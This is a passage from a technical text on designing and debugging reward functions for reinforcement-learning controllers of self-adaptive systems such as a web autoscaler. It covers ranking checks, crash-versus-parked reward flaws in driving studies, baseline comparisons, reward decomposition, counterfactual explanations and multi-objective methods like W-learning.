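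With dozens of trajectories, it helps to have a single figure. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the *trajectory alignment coefficient* for this purpose. It takes every pair that a person has ranked and counts the pairs on which the returns agree (P) and disagree (Q). Without ties, the coefficient is:

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. The example has two agreements and one disagreement, so it scores 1/3. With ties, the denominator becomes √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)). *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines X₀ as the number of pairs tied only in the returns and Y₀ as the number tied only in the person's ranking. The person doesn't have to rank everything, which is useful when some trajectories are hard to compare. But the coefficient counts all pairs equally. Ranking an outage above normal service lowers it by as much as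 swapping two trajectories that the owner can barely tell apart, so developers should also read the misranked pairs.

### Cars that should have stayed parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) tried this simple check on published reward functions for self-driving cars. They collected 19 publications and examined ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the returns of a trajectory in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and of one in which it stays parked.

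Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. In a simplified example from Knox, a car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 point for crashing, so its return is 3, while the parked car's is 0. One of the seven published rewards gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage, the amount the car earned by moving 0.02 millimetres. The crash also ended the drive, so the car earned nothing for the rest of the route, but it kept the points it already had.

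#### How much risk does the reward accept?

The two remaining rewards ranked the crash below staying parked, but they may still be unsafe. Suppose a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50, which is the right order. A car that crashes on one trip in ten still has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so driving scores higher than staying parked.

To find how much risk a reward accepts, developers can look for its *indifference point*. They take a bad outcome A, a safe outcome B and a good outcome C, and solve for the probability *p* of the good outcome at which gambling is worth exactly as much as playing safe:

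G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

G is the return. In the example, 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p = 5/6, and the reward favours driving unless the car crashes on more than one trip in six.

Knox and colleagues converted these probabilities into kilometres per collision and compared them with American accident figures. Even by the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver would have been acceptable. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but the gap is too large for either to matter much.

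If the collision penalty is large, a learner that still drives badly may score better by staying parked, and then it never practises. A designer could defend a small penalty for this reason. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

In other checks, they found that at least 13 of the 19 reward functions encouraged behaviour such as staying in the middle of the lane, which is only a hint about how to drive well. Eight of these 13 were among the ten they examined closely, and none of the eight publications separated such hints from the goal. In their admittedly subjective judgement, all ten left out something that matters, such as passengers' comfort.

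This is unusually firm evidence about the formulas, because the return of a crash doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. It is weaker evidence of how the trained cars drove. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the published behaviour, perhaps because the designers had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the cars stopped exploiting them. A self-adaptive system that keeps learning on live traffic has more time to find loopholes that this process missed.

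The same calculation works for SWIM. Suppose the owner could keep a spare server running for an hour, which would lower the reward by 60 × 0.25 = 15 points. Without the spare, a surge would raise response time from 0.2 seconds to 5 for ten minutes, lowering the reward by 4 × (0.316 + 0.70) × 10, or about 41 points. Keeping the spare therefore gives a higher expected reward only if the chance of a surge in that hour is above 15/41, or 37%. An owner who would want the spare at a 10% chance has found a fault in the reward function, and could explain it without knowing anything about weights.

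### Scoring policies that learn nothing

The parked car is an example of a trivial policy, one that follows a fixed rule whatever happens. Developers can run a few of these in a simulator and compare their returns with the learner's:

| Trivial policy | What a suspiciously high return suggests |
|---|---|
| Never adapt | The penalty for changes is too large, or the traffic is too steady for adaptation to matter |
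| Always run the most servers | Servers cost too little in the reward |
| Always run the fewest servers | Slow pages cost too little |
| Choose actions at random | The reward hardly depends on the actions |

For instance, under steady heavy traffic, the reward in the ranking example gives 1.07 points per minute to a site that always runs four servers without recommendations, but only 0.97 to one that always runs six servers with full recommendations. The developer could have seen from these two figures alone that the reward undervalued revenue.

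Developers can also use the reward function to score what the current controller already does. *CriticHack* (2026) tests this idea on robots that train on a learned reward computed from images. Such a robot might pick up the wrong object and still earn a high reward. Before training, the check runs the robot's initial policy for one batch of attempts, labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and computes the average reward for the wrong-object failures, the successes, and all attempts. Across nine studies, seven of them with predictions made before training, the check flagged exactly the cases where training on the learned reward led to more wrong-object attempts than training on the true reward. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

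Nine studies of robots don't show that this would work for an autoscaler, but it takes little effort to try because most sites have logs from their old rules. A developer would mark the hours that the owner considers bad and check whether the candidate reward scores them lower. This can catch only failures that are already in the logs, so it would miss a new one, such as the highway learner parking its cars on the slip road.

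### Comparing with a controller that operators would use

Once a learner has trained in a simulator, developers usually compare it with something simpler. The result depends heavily on what they choose.

Khilji and colleagues re-examined three influential learned controllers. DeepRM divides a cluster's resources among jobs, Decima schedules jobs made of interdependent steps, and the autoscaler by Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini adds and removes copies of a program. Before running the tests, they registered nine predictions that each controller would degrade more than a conventional method under each of three disturbances, which were measurements that arrive late, workloads with a few very long tasks, and small deliberate distortions of the learner's input.

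Seven of the nine predictions failed. Khilji and colleagues don't read this as good news for learned controllers, because in several tests the rival had broken down. DeepRM's rival did nothing in 68.6% of the steps with late measurements. When they changed how the test handled an outdated action, DeepRM's lead shrank by 63%.

The autoscaler is the clearest case. Khilji and colleagues first compared it with the threshold rule that came with its simulator, then with their own version of the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes. The table shows the learner's advantage in units of the autoscaler's weighted cost. A negative figure means that the conventional controller was cheaper:

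| Condition | Against the bundled rule | Against the Kubernetes-style controller |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Measurements 10 seconds late | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Some very long tasks | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Distorted input | −91.0 | −36.8 |

With late measurements, the bundled rule kept swinging between its lowest and highest number of copies, and the load repeatedly reached about three times what the running copies could handle. The Kubernetes-style controller stayed steady because it ignores deviations of up to 10% from its target and waits 300 seconds before removing copies. The learner, the traffic and the cost formula were the same in both comparisons, so changing only the controller it was compared with reduced the learner's advantage from 965 to 23.

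The result also depended on how the Kubernetes-style controller was tuned. Khilji and colleagues tried eight configurations of it, and the learner's advantage with late measurements never exceeded 62. When the controller aimed for processor use of 60% or more, it beat the learner even with late measurements.

#### What one weighted cost leaves out

The figure of 965 is calculated correctly, but it could result from either a good learner or a broken rival rule. A plot of the number of copies over time would have immediately shown the rule swinging between its limits.

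The weights also affect how large the difference between two systems' scores looks. When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight on reconfigurations, which the autoscaler makes often, from 0.01 to 0.30, the bundled rule's lead in normal conditions grew about fivefold. An operator who cares about stability would therefore see the autoscaler lose by a wide margin instead of a modest one.

They recommend reporting missed service targets, reconfigurations, overload peaks and slow requests separately, so that readers can apply their own weights. Separate figures also help to locate a fault. If the learner earns less reward than a conventional controller, then a better policy exists and the learner hasn't found it, so the algorithm or the amount of training needs to change. If it earns more reward but does worse on the figures the owner cares about, the reward is wrong. A single weighted score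 used for both training and evaluation can't reveal this second problem.

Developers should test a policy in the form in which it will run, so those who plan to stop the learning once a policy seems good enough should test it with learning stopped. The autoscaler normally keeps learning while it runs. When Khilji and colleagues froze its policy, its cost rose from about 204 to 609. With late measurements, the frozen policy did worse than the bundled rule by 234, whereas the learning one did better by 965.

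These results don't show that learning is useless for such systems, since Decima beat a stronger conventional scheduler in all four conditions. However, its published 21% improvement can't be reproduced from the released software, where its lead over the best conventional scheduler included was 3.0%. The re-examination covers only three controllers, all in simulators that leave out much of what happens on real machines. It provides strong evidence that comparison with a weak rival can make a result look impressive, but much weaker evidence about how learned controllers would perform in production.

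A program can keep making the same comparison after release. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a few lines of code that flag any high-reward episode in which slow requests, lost data or safety violations exceeded a limit. On a website, this code would flag the hours in which the learner earned a high reward despite performing badly by the owner's standards.

### Splitting a decision into its components

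A flag shows that something is wrong with a decision but not which part of the reward led to it. An ordinary learner's Q-values can't identify that part either, because each action has a single Q-value that combines satisfaction, revenue and cost.

In *reward decomposition*, developers train a separate action-value function for each reward component. The learner then has separate estimates of future satisfaction, revenue and cost after adding a server, for example. It adds up the estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. Feit and colleagues built this into XRL-DINE, a tool for inspecting self-adaptive systems that learn.

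Here is an invented decision with three actions. The values include the weights:

| Action | Satisfaction | Revenue | Cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | **22.0** | 9.0 | −8.0 | **23.0** |
| Add a server | 21.8 | **9.6** | −8.9 | 22.5 |
| Remove a server | 20.3 | 8.8 | **−7.6** | 21.5 |

The learner does nothing. Satisfaction agrees with this choice, but revenue alone would have added a server and cost alone would have removed one.

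Raw values like these are hard to compare, since most of each number is the same for every action. XRL-DINE therefore also shows *relative dominance*, which subtracts each component's lowest value from the rest of its column:

| Action | Satisfaction | Revenue | Cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Add a server | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Remove a server | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

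Satisfaction is the main reason for choosing to do nothing rather than remove a server, but it now looks like the main reason for doing nothing overall. Compared with adding a server, satisfaction favors doing nothing by only 0.2, while revenue favors adding one by 0.6. Cost decides the choice by favoring doing nothing by 0.9. A single terrible action would make the satisfaction column even more misleading. If the learner could also shut down every server, with a satisfaction value of 2, the column would read 20.0, 19.8 and 18.3, and satisfaction would seem to outweigh everything else. Subtracting one action's row from the other's is a safer way to find out why the learner chose one over the other.

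Nobody can study every decision of a system that makes one each minute, so the tool selects some. It flags a decision when a component would have chosen a different action and its values for the actions differ by more than a set threshold. It then fills in a sentence with the action that component favoured and the goal that mattered more. By changing the threshold, Feit and colleagues could move the share of decisions flagged over 62,000 steps from almost none to 100%. The tool also marks moments when a component's outlook is better or worse than it would be after any available action. It finds these moments by training a second neural network to predict the result of each action.

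### The surge that SWIM met by dimming

Feit and colleagues demonstrated the tool on the earlier surge, in which SWIM's learner removed two servers and switched off the optional content. The recording begins at step 22,575. Counting from there, requests peaked briefly at step 2, then rose again between steps 4 and 6 and stayed high. The learner had removed the two servers by step 5. Satisfaction fell, then recovered after the learner lowered the dimmer in two moves. The learner did nothing from step 7 to step 13.

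From the actions alone, a developer couldn't tell whether the learner had misjudged the traffic or had correctly followed a reward that undervalues revenue.

The separate values help here. From step 2 to step 13, the revenue component favoured adding servers, but the learner chose otherwise every time. At step 13, doing nothing was only slightly ahead of adding a server, while removing one had less than half as much relative dominance. Cost put doing nothing ahead. (The invented table above follows this pattern.) The learner added a server immediately afterwards.

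The value for revenue was higher with more servers, even though SWIM's revenue formula contains the traffic and the dimmer but not the number of servers. Feit and colleagues explain that extra servers would let the learner raise the dimmer again without slowing pages. The value for revenue therefore includes money from a later action. This suggests that the learner had picked up the connection between servers and revenue, but that the reward didn't make adding servers worthwhile. If the owner wants that revenue, the developer has a good reason to look at the weights.

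The developer can also use the values to estimate roughly how much to change a weight. In the invented table, adding a server overtakes doing nothing once revenue counts 1.1/0.6, or about 1.8, times as much, which would raise its weight from 2 to about 3.7. This is only a starting point, because the values are based on the learner continuing to follow its old policy, and a new weight would change that policy. The developer therefore has to let the system learn again and check the result.

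The display can mislead. All three components improved at step 7 because the learner had stopped making changes and no longer incurred the penalty that Feit and colleagues subtract from every component, not because the service had got better. They also warn that overlapping components and delayed effects, such as a server's boot time, make the values harder to interpret. The method needs Q-values, so it doesn't work with algorithms that adjust the policy directly. All the values are the learner's estimates, so if the learner is wrong about what a server does, the display will contain the same error.

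### Can engineers use it?

Metzger and colleagues tested the tool on 54 people. They describe the participants as software engineers from academia and industry, but 82% were students or researchers and 11% worked in industry. Each participant read an introduction, could use the dashboard for 21 steps of the SWIM episode, and answered eight single-choice questions.

On average, they answered 76% correctly, compared with 21% for guessing, and took a little over a minute per question. A third of them got all eight right. The results by type of question were:

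| What the questions asked | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Why the system is in its current state | 80% |
| Why the learner chose this action over another, and how clear the choice was | 72% |
| Which goal the learner was pursuing, and which goals the alternatives would have served | 77% |

The two hardest questions, with 61% and 63% of answers correct, were in the middle group. This is a little worrying, because a developer looking for a fault in a trade-off mostly needs to know why the learner chose one action over another.

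Metzger and colleagues also asked control questions to check whether people had understood the introduction. Only 22 of the 54 answered them all correctly, and that group scored 82% on the main questions. Opinions of the tool were fairly positive, with 64% of ratings favourable for usefulness and 53% for ease of use. However, 28% of the ease-of-use ratings were unfavourable.

The study had no comparison group. Metzger and colleagues argue that one would have been unfair, since people without the tool could only have guessed. That would be reasonable if they had no other information, but a developer would normally have a log of the measurements, actions and rewards, and might be able to answer some of the questions from it. The study shows that people with the dashboard do much better than chance, but not how much of this is due to the decomposition. Metzger and colleagues suggest comparing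 XRL-DINE with the two older techniques it combines.

Participants also did not see the reward function. Withholding it made sense for measuring whether the explanations were sufficient, because participants could otherwise have read the weights from the formula instead of using the dashboard. However, a developer who is debugging a reward has the formula and needs to decide which part to change. No participant had to find a planted fault or repair anything.

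The 76% therefore measures how well people understood the learner's decisions. Understanding is probably necessary for a good repair, but it may not be enough, since many trained people in the hungry-thirsty experiment wrote a faulty reward for a tiny grid. A more direct test would give engineers a reward with a known fault, such as a missing revenue term, and have half of them use the dashboard and half use ordinary logs. It would then compare the share of each group whose corrected reward led to the behaviour the owner wanted.

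### What would have changed the decision?

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a similar situation in which the learner would have acted differently. An example is "The software would have added a server if there had been 20% more requests." An owner can understand this without knowing what a Q-value is.

Gajcin and colleagues released EARL, a Python library with four methods for generating such explanations. It works with any kind of learner, including those that XRL-DINE can't handle. They tested it on the CitiBikes simulation, where 38 measurements describe each state, and picked 100 states in which the choice of action mattered a lot. Every method found an explanation for 99% of them:

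| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Measurements changed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate a state from recorded data | Over 13 hours | Under 1 ms | 26 of 38 | 82% |
| Search a tree of later actions | None | 191 s | 12 of 38 | 100% |
| Evolve a sequence of later actions | None | 35 s | 22 of 38 | 100% |
| Evolve a different past | None | 71 s | 23 of 38 | 100% |

An implausible explanation might involve a station with more bikes than it has room for. The three search methods avoid such explanations because they consider only states that the simulator can reach.

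Even the method that changes the fewest measurements changes 12 at once. An explanation like "The software would have sent fewer bikes if these 12 things had been different" is hard to learn from, and each method gave only one such alternative per state. Gajcin and colleagues didn't test the explanations on people, so there is no figure to compare with the 76%.

The larger difficulty in using counterfactuals to find faults in a reward is that they describe the learner's policy and not the reward. An owner may well object on learning that the site would have added a server only after traffic had doubled. But the explanation would be the same whether the reward set the price of a server too high, undervalued customers or penalized changes too heavily, or the learner had too little training. Counterfactuals seem most useful for collecting objections from people who don't read formulas. A developer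 can turn each objection into a pair of trajectories and run the ranking check on it.

They are also hard to produce for a live system. The search methods have to return the system to an earlier state and try something else, which is possible only in a simulator. The method that works from recordings doesn't need to do this, but Gajcin and colleagues gave it 500,000 recorded steps. A website that makes one decision a minute would take 347 days to collect that many.

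## Keeping the goals separate and changing priorities at run time

A reward function can pass all of these checks and still become wrong when the owner's priorities change. Suppose the owner of an online shop normally values revenue most but wants the fastest possible pages in the week before Christmas. If a single weighted reward combines both goals, the developers have to change the weights and let the system learn again, and it may not finish learning before Christmas.

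*Multi-objective reinforcement learning* doesn't fix the weights in advance. It describes the task as a *multi-objective Markov decision process*, which Mone and colleagues define as a Markov decision process whose reward is a vector with a separate number for each of two or more goals.

In SWIM, the reward for one interval might be (−0.5, 0.6, −1.0) for satisfaction, revenue and cost. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, an ordinary learner would receive only the total, −1.8, and couldn't recover the three scores from it. If the learner keeps the vector, the return is a vector too. One policy *dominates* another if its return is at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. Often neither policy dominates, so there is no single best policy until someone states their priorities.

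### A set of policies or one adjustable policy

One approach is to learn several policies along the Pareto front and let the owner pick one. Each policy is usually best for a range of weights, so the learner doesn't need a separate policy for every set of weights. A *convex coverage set* contains a best policy for every set of weights. The *optimistic linear support* algorithm finds this set of policies by choosing which weights to try next.

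Samin, Bencomo and Sawyer (2022), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, illustrate the algorithm with two goals. Call them speed and content, and let *w* be the weight of speed and 1 − *w* the weight of content:

1. Learning with *w* = 1 gives a policy that scores (8, 1). Learning with *w* = 0 gives one that scores (2, 7).
2. The two policies have equal weighted scores when 8w + (1 − w) = 2w + 7(1 − w), which is at *w* = 0.5. Both are worth 4.5 there.
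3. Learning with *w* = 0.5 gives a third policy, (6, 5), which is worth 5.5.
4. The new policy ties with the other two at *w* = 1/3 and *w* = 2/3. The algorithm tries those weights as well, and stops if it finds nothing better.

If the search stops there, five rounds of learning have produced three policies. The owner can compare the three pairs of scores without thinking about *w*. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combined this search with neural networks so it could handle much larger inputs.

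The other approach is to train one policy network that takes both the state and the weights as input, using many different weights during training. Afterwards, a change of priorities takes effect at the next decision. But the policy behaves differently for every setting of the weights, so developers can test only a sample of its behaviours before release, whereas they could test each of three separate policies thoroughly.

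Both approaches usually rely on weighted sums, so they also miss policies that no weights can select. In the original Deep-Sea Treasure game, weights can select only two policies, so *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) redrew the map to make each treasure the best target for about 10% of weights. The new map is a good test of whether a learner can follow changing weights, but it doesn't show that a real website would have as many useful settings.

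### Letting the largest loss decide

A system can also give each goal its own learner and settle their disagreements one decision at a time. In *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (Tajmajer, 2017), each goal has a separate network, and developers can change the priorities after learning. An older method, *W-learning*, resolves disagreements by asking which goal would lose most. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, developed it for robots with several goals. It works like this:

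1. Each learner has its own reward and Q-values, and suggests the action with its highest Q-value.
2. Each learner also keeps a W-value for the state, which estimates how much it loses when the system follows another learner's suggestion.
3. The system follows the suggestion with the highest W-value.
4. Every other learner compares the return it expected from its own suggestion with what it now expects, and adjusts its W-value:

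W ← (1 − α)W + α[Q(s, a) − (r + γ max Q(s′, b))]

Here *a* is the learner's own suggestion, *r* is the reward it received after the other learner's action, *s′* is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions *b* available in *s′*. The winner's W-value stays the same because its expected loss is zero, so updates would lower the W-value until another learner won.

Hribar, Hackett and Dusparic (2023), in *Deep W-Networks*, replaced the tables of Q-values and W-values with neural networks, so the method can be used when there are too many states for a table. This version is also called Deep W-Learning.

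#### A decision with three goals

Suppose traffic on the SWIM site is rising, and the learners have these invented Q-values:

| Action | Satisfaction | Revenue | Cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a server | **10** | **5** | 0 | 15 |
| Lower the dimmer | 9 | 3 | 5 | **17** |
| Do nothing | 2 | 4.5 | **6** | 12.5 |

The satisfaction and revenue learners suggest adding a server, and the cost learner suggests doing nothing. If the system does nothing, the satisfaction learner loses 10 − 2 = 8 points. If it adds a server, the cost learner loses 6 points. The satisfaction learner's loss would be larger, so the system adds a server.

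The W-values approach these losses gradually. Suppose the system does nothing, and the satisfaction learner receives a reward of −0.7 and reaches a state whose best Q-value is 3. With γ = 0.9, its new estimate is −0.7 + 2.7 = 2, so it has lost 8 points. With α = 0.1, its W-value rises from 0 to 0.8.

Adding up the Q-values selects a different action, lowering the dimmer. W-learning can't choose that action because none of the learners suggested it. A later paper, *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996), gives W-learning the subtitle "Minimize the Worst Unhappiness", but W-learning does this only among the suggested actions. Lowering the dimmer would have set no goal back by more than 2 points.

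The methods can also choose different actions when each good action is the best one for at least one goal. Suppose the satisfaction goal loses 5 points if no server is added, while the server budget and a separate energy goal lose 3 points each if one is added. Summing the Q-values favours not adding the server, because the total loss is 5 rather than 6. W-learning favours adding it, because that avoids the largest single loss, which is 5. W-learning can therefore prevent lasting harm to one goal even when the other action is better for most goals, if each of those goals has less to lose.

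With only two goals and accurate W-values, W-learning chooses the same action as adding the Q-values unless some third action has a higher sum than both learners' suggestions. Suppose the first learner suggests action A and the second suggests B. The first wins if Q₁(A) − Q₁(B) is greater than Q₂(B) − Q₂(A), which rearranges to Q₁(A) + Q₂(A) > Q₁(B) + Q₂(B). W-learning therefore picks whichever of the two suggestions has the higher sum.

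#### The weights are still there

In W-learning, the sizes of the rewards act as weights. Multiplying all of one learner's rewards by ten doesn't change its best policy, but it makes that learner's losses ten times as large, so it wins many more decisions.

Humphrys tested several methods on a simulated house robot that has to put out fires, clean up dirt, watch strangers and return to its charger. A single Q-learner scored 6.3 points per 100 steps, and a hand-written program with a strict order of priorities scored 8.6. Two versions of W-learning scored 13.4 and 14.9. The best result, 18.2, came from a version that calculates the losses directly from the Q-values, as in the example above, instead of learning W-values. This version works whenever the learners share actions, as they would in SWIM.

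However, Humphrys used a genetic algorithm to find the reward sizes for the W-learning versions, testing about 60 combinations in each of about 30 generations. The single learner had no comparable search. The algorithm also needed an overall score to compare combinations, so someone still had to define success even with separate learners.

### Deep W-Learning on a web server

Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic (2024) seem to have been the first to test Deep W-Learning on a self-adaptive system, in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Optimisation in Autonomous Systems*. They used the Emergent Web Server, which can swap its components while it runs. Different request handlers, HTTP modules, compression methods and caches give 42 configurations. Every three seconds, the learner picked a configuration to keep both average response time and cost low. The server has no real cost measure, so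 they generated costs at random and set up some cases in which the low-cost configurations were slow.

They compared Deep W-Learning with two methods that add the two scores together. One was a deep Q-network (DQN), an ordinary Q-learner with a neural network. The other, ε-greedy, almost always picks the configuration with the best record so far. The table shows the averages for the last hundred steps over eight runs, and lower is better:

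| Method | Response time | Cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep W-Learning | 0.236 ± 0.120 | 0.168 ± 0.142 | 0.404 |
| DQN | 0.248 ± 0.041 | 0.139 ± 0.019 | 0.387 |
| ε-greedy | 0.252 ± 0.055 | 0.119 ± 0.000 | 0.371 |

Deep W-Learning was 5% faster than DQN but cost 21% more. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are within the uncertainty bounds. The simplest method ranks first on the sums, which are not in their table. It settled on one configuration after about 70 steps, while Deep W-Learning kept alternating between several.

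With two goals, Deep W-Learning should pick whichever suggestion has the higher sum of Q-values, so the close results are unsurprising. The test shows that the method works on a web server, but because the priorities stayed fixed, it doesn't show whether the method adapts better when they change.

The update rule that Rosero and colleagues print is worth checking before anyone implements the method. Its first Q-value is for the action the system actually took. Taken literally, this would make every expected loss about zero once the Q-values are accurate. It may be only a slip in the notation, but Humphrys's version measures a loss because it uses the Q-value of the action the learner itself suggested.

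### Goals that bid for control

Some systems don't have a fixed list of goals. A hosting company, for example, might have a separate latency target for each customer, and customers come and go. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) presents a method for such cases. Each goal has a policy that picks an action and a bid, and the policy with the highest bid controls the system for a fixed number of steps. The software adds a copy of the same trained policy when a goal appears and removes that copy when the goal disappears.

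The reward function penalizes bids, because otherwise every policy would learn to bid the maximum. Only the winner loses reward in proportion to its bid in the *Winner-Pays* version, while every bidder does in the *All-Pay* version. If control earns a policy 3 extra points of reward and each unit of its bid subtracts 0.5, winning is worthwhile with any bid below 6.

Shabadi and Mallik prove that the policy that would gain most from control wins the auction with Winner-Pays, under certain conditions. With All-Pay, it wins with probability 1 − G₂/(2G₁), where G₁ is its gain and G₂ is the next-largest gain. If the gains are 10 and 8, it wins only 60% of the time.

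They tested both versions on a simulated robot that feeds cats before they wander off, and on two Atari games in which each enemy ship counts as a goal. The cat score is the number of requests served minus the number that expired. These are averages over ten runs:

| Method | Cats | Assault | Air Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-Pay auction | 72.5 | 577 | 3,870 |
| Winner-Pays auction | 49.4 | 556 | 3,903 |
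| Deep W-Learning | −10.3 | 311 | 2,438 |
| Single PPO learner, best version | −14.2 | 359 | 3,549 |

Policies trained with eight cats still did well with up to 14. All-Pay scored best with the cats despite its weaker theoretical guarantee, so the theorems don't fully explain the results.

Shabadi and Mallik suggest that Deep W-Learning did badly because the goals were too similar. All the cats had similar Q-values, and over a long task it makes little difference which cat the robot serves in the next few steps. The measured losses were therefore too small to guide the choice. Goals as different as latency and cost might not have this problem, so the result doesn't rule out Deep W-Learning for SWIM.

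The auction assumes that all goals are of the same kind, so it would suit the hosting company's latency targets better than a mixture of latency, revenue and cost. It can also favor one urgent goal over many others. If one cat is about to leave a corner and seven are waiting in the opposite corner, the robot may go to the one, even if feeding the seven would earn more reward.

### Changing the weights while the system runs

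A system that plans with a model can adopt new weights without learning again. Wohlrab, Meira-Góes and Vierhauser (2022), in *Run-Time Adaptation of Quality Attributes for Automated Planning*, let stakeholders revise both weights and limits during operation. In their example, a warehouse robot has three possible routes, which differ in safety, travel time and how far they intrude on people's privacy. At first, all three goals have equal weight. Then the robot has to carry something dangerous, so the weights become 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for time and 0 for privacy. In a further case, location 5 also becomes unavailable. The routes' utilities are:

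| Route | Equal weights | Safety first | Safety first, location 5 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Via 2 and 3 | 0.243 | **0.607** | **0.457** |
| Via 4 and 3 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.000 |
| Via 4 and 5 | **0.371** | 0.011 | Not allowed |

A robot that kept its old route after the first change would have a utility of 0.011 instead of 0.607. The difference shows how much a change of priorities can matter, but it isn't evidence that the software plans well, because the best route under the new weights can never score lower than the old one. Wohlrab and colleagues describe the evaluation as preliminary.

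The last column also shows the problem of a moving range again. The route via 2 and 3 is as safe and as fast as before, but its utility falls from 0.607 to 0.457 because each score is relative to the worst remaining route.

If two limits conflict, the software can apply a rule such as averaging them, which turns "at least 10" and "at most 6" into "exactly 8" and satisfies neither. Wohlrab and colleagues suggest averaging only as a possible default for soft limits. For hard limits, the software asks the stakeholders.

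#### Priorities when the state is uncertain

Samin and colleagues built a system called Pri-AwaRE for software that can't directly observe whether it is meeting its goals. The system keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state. If the belief gives an 80% chance that packet loss is acceptable, the system weights the returns for that case by 0.8 and the returns for the other case by 0.2. It plans with probabilities supplied by experts and calculates a separate return for each goal.

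One test used a simulated campus network of 15 battery-powered devices. The targets were to use at most 20 coulombs of charge and lose at most 20% of data packets. Without adaptation, the network used between 25 and 44 coulombs. With Pri-AwaRE, it averaged 17.9 coulombs and lost 14.2% of packets. RE-STORM, an earlier system with a single combined reward, used about as much energy as Pri-AwaRE but exceeded the packet-loss target more often.

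The other test used the network of 25 data mirrors. When simulated faults made the network less reliable, Pri-AwaRE chose the layout with redundant links 35.8% of the time, compared with 21.4% for RE-STORM, and met the reliability target more often. But a version of RE-STORM that revises its single reward while running kept reliability even higher, so Pri-AwaRE's advantage may come more from updating priorities than from keeping the rewards separate.

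It's also debatable whether Pri-AwaRE changes priorities in the usual sense. Samin and colleagues call the expected return for each goal its "tuned" priority, but a return measures how well a goal is likely to be met, while a priority usually means how much the goal matters. In one decision, the cheaper layout had returns of 392.1 for cost, 388.2 for reliability and 395.3 for performance, while the redundant layout had 386.7, 392.1 and 386.2. Pri-AwaRE chose the cheaper layout, and simply adding up the returns would have led to the same choice, with totals of about 1,176 and 1,165.

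The search algorithm supplies the weights, and the system picks the policy with the highest weighted return. Taken literally, this rule would favour extreme weights. In the example with speed and content, the highest weighted score is 8, which requires putting all the weight on speed.

#### A learner that sets another learner's weights

In MAMO, the framework by Filippini that searched for a penalty on rejected requests, the higher-level learner has its own reward. The reward is zero if the average rejection probability exceeds 5%, and otherwise it is higher when the replicas cost less to run. The owner no longer has to choose the weights, but must choose the 5% limit and decide that only cost matters below it.

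Mistakes at this level can be just as harmful. The written description sets the reward equal to the cost when the limit is met, which would make the learner look for high-cost configurations. Negating the cost wouldn't work either, because every success would then score below the zero given for breaking the limit. Something like 1 minus the cost, with costs scaled between 0 and 1, would give the intended order.

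The search is also slow. The weight can take 101 values, and at more than ten days of training for each, trying them all would take nearly three years. A good search would try far fewer values, but Filippini hasn't yet compared this one with simpler alternatives such as Bayesian optimisation or optimistic linear support. This approach also doesn't avoid relearning when the owner's priorities change. If the owner changed the limit from 5% to 2%, the higher-level learner would have to adapt to a new reward.

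### Who chooses?

An owner with a set of policies can choose among them by their results, but the scores may leave out something important. Software by Mone and colleagues can help by finding policies with similar scores but different behaviour. It finds each policy's nearest neighbours by score and again by behaviour, and measures how well the two lists agree. It also divides the difference in behaviour between two policies by their difference in score. Suppose two SWIM policies have almost the same average latency and cost, but one runs six servers all day and the other switches between three and nine. The ratio for this pair would be very high, so an engineer would know to look at these two policies.

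This is especially useful for a system that switches policies while it runs. An owner who asks for slightly faster pages might expect a slight change but get a site that constantly starts and stops servers. Mone and colleagues tested the method only on small grid worlds and simulated robots, so we can only guess how useful it would be for a website.

Often several people have a legitimate say in a system's priorities. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) discuss an environmental monitoring drone that may need to fly closer to wildlife or record more of what local residents do to get better data. Autili and colleagues separate *hard ethics*, the limits set by law and safety rules, from *soft ethics*, the choices that remain within those limits. Reasonable people can disagree about soft ethics, and their preferences may change with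 the season or the place. The paper therefore proposes that systems collect these preferences and negotiate between them during operation. Developers would specify how the system gathers and updates preferences, rather than the preferences themselves.

This is a position paper with no working system, and it leaves the hardest part open, which is how to turn a disagreement into a decision. The three policies for speed and content show what a simple compromise might look like. Suppose one group gives speed a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2:

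| Policy (speed, content) | Value to the first group | Value to the second group |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 1) | **6.6** | 2.4 |
| (6, 5) | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| (2, 7) | 3.0 | **6.0** |

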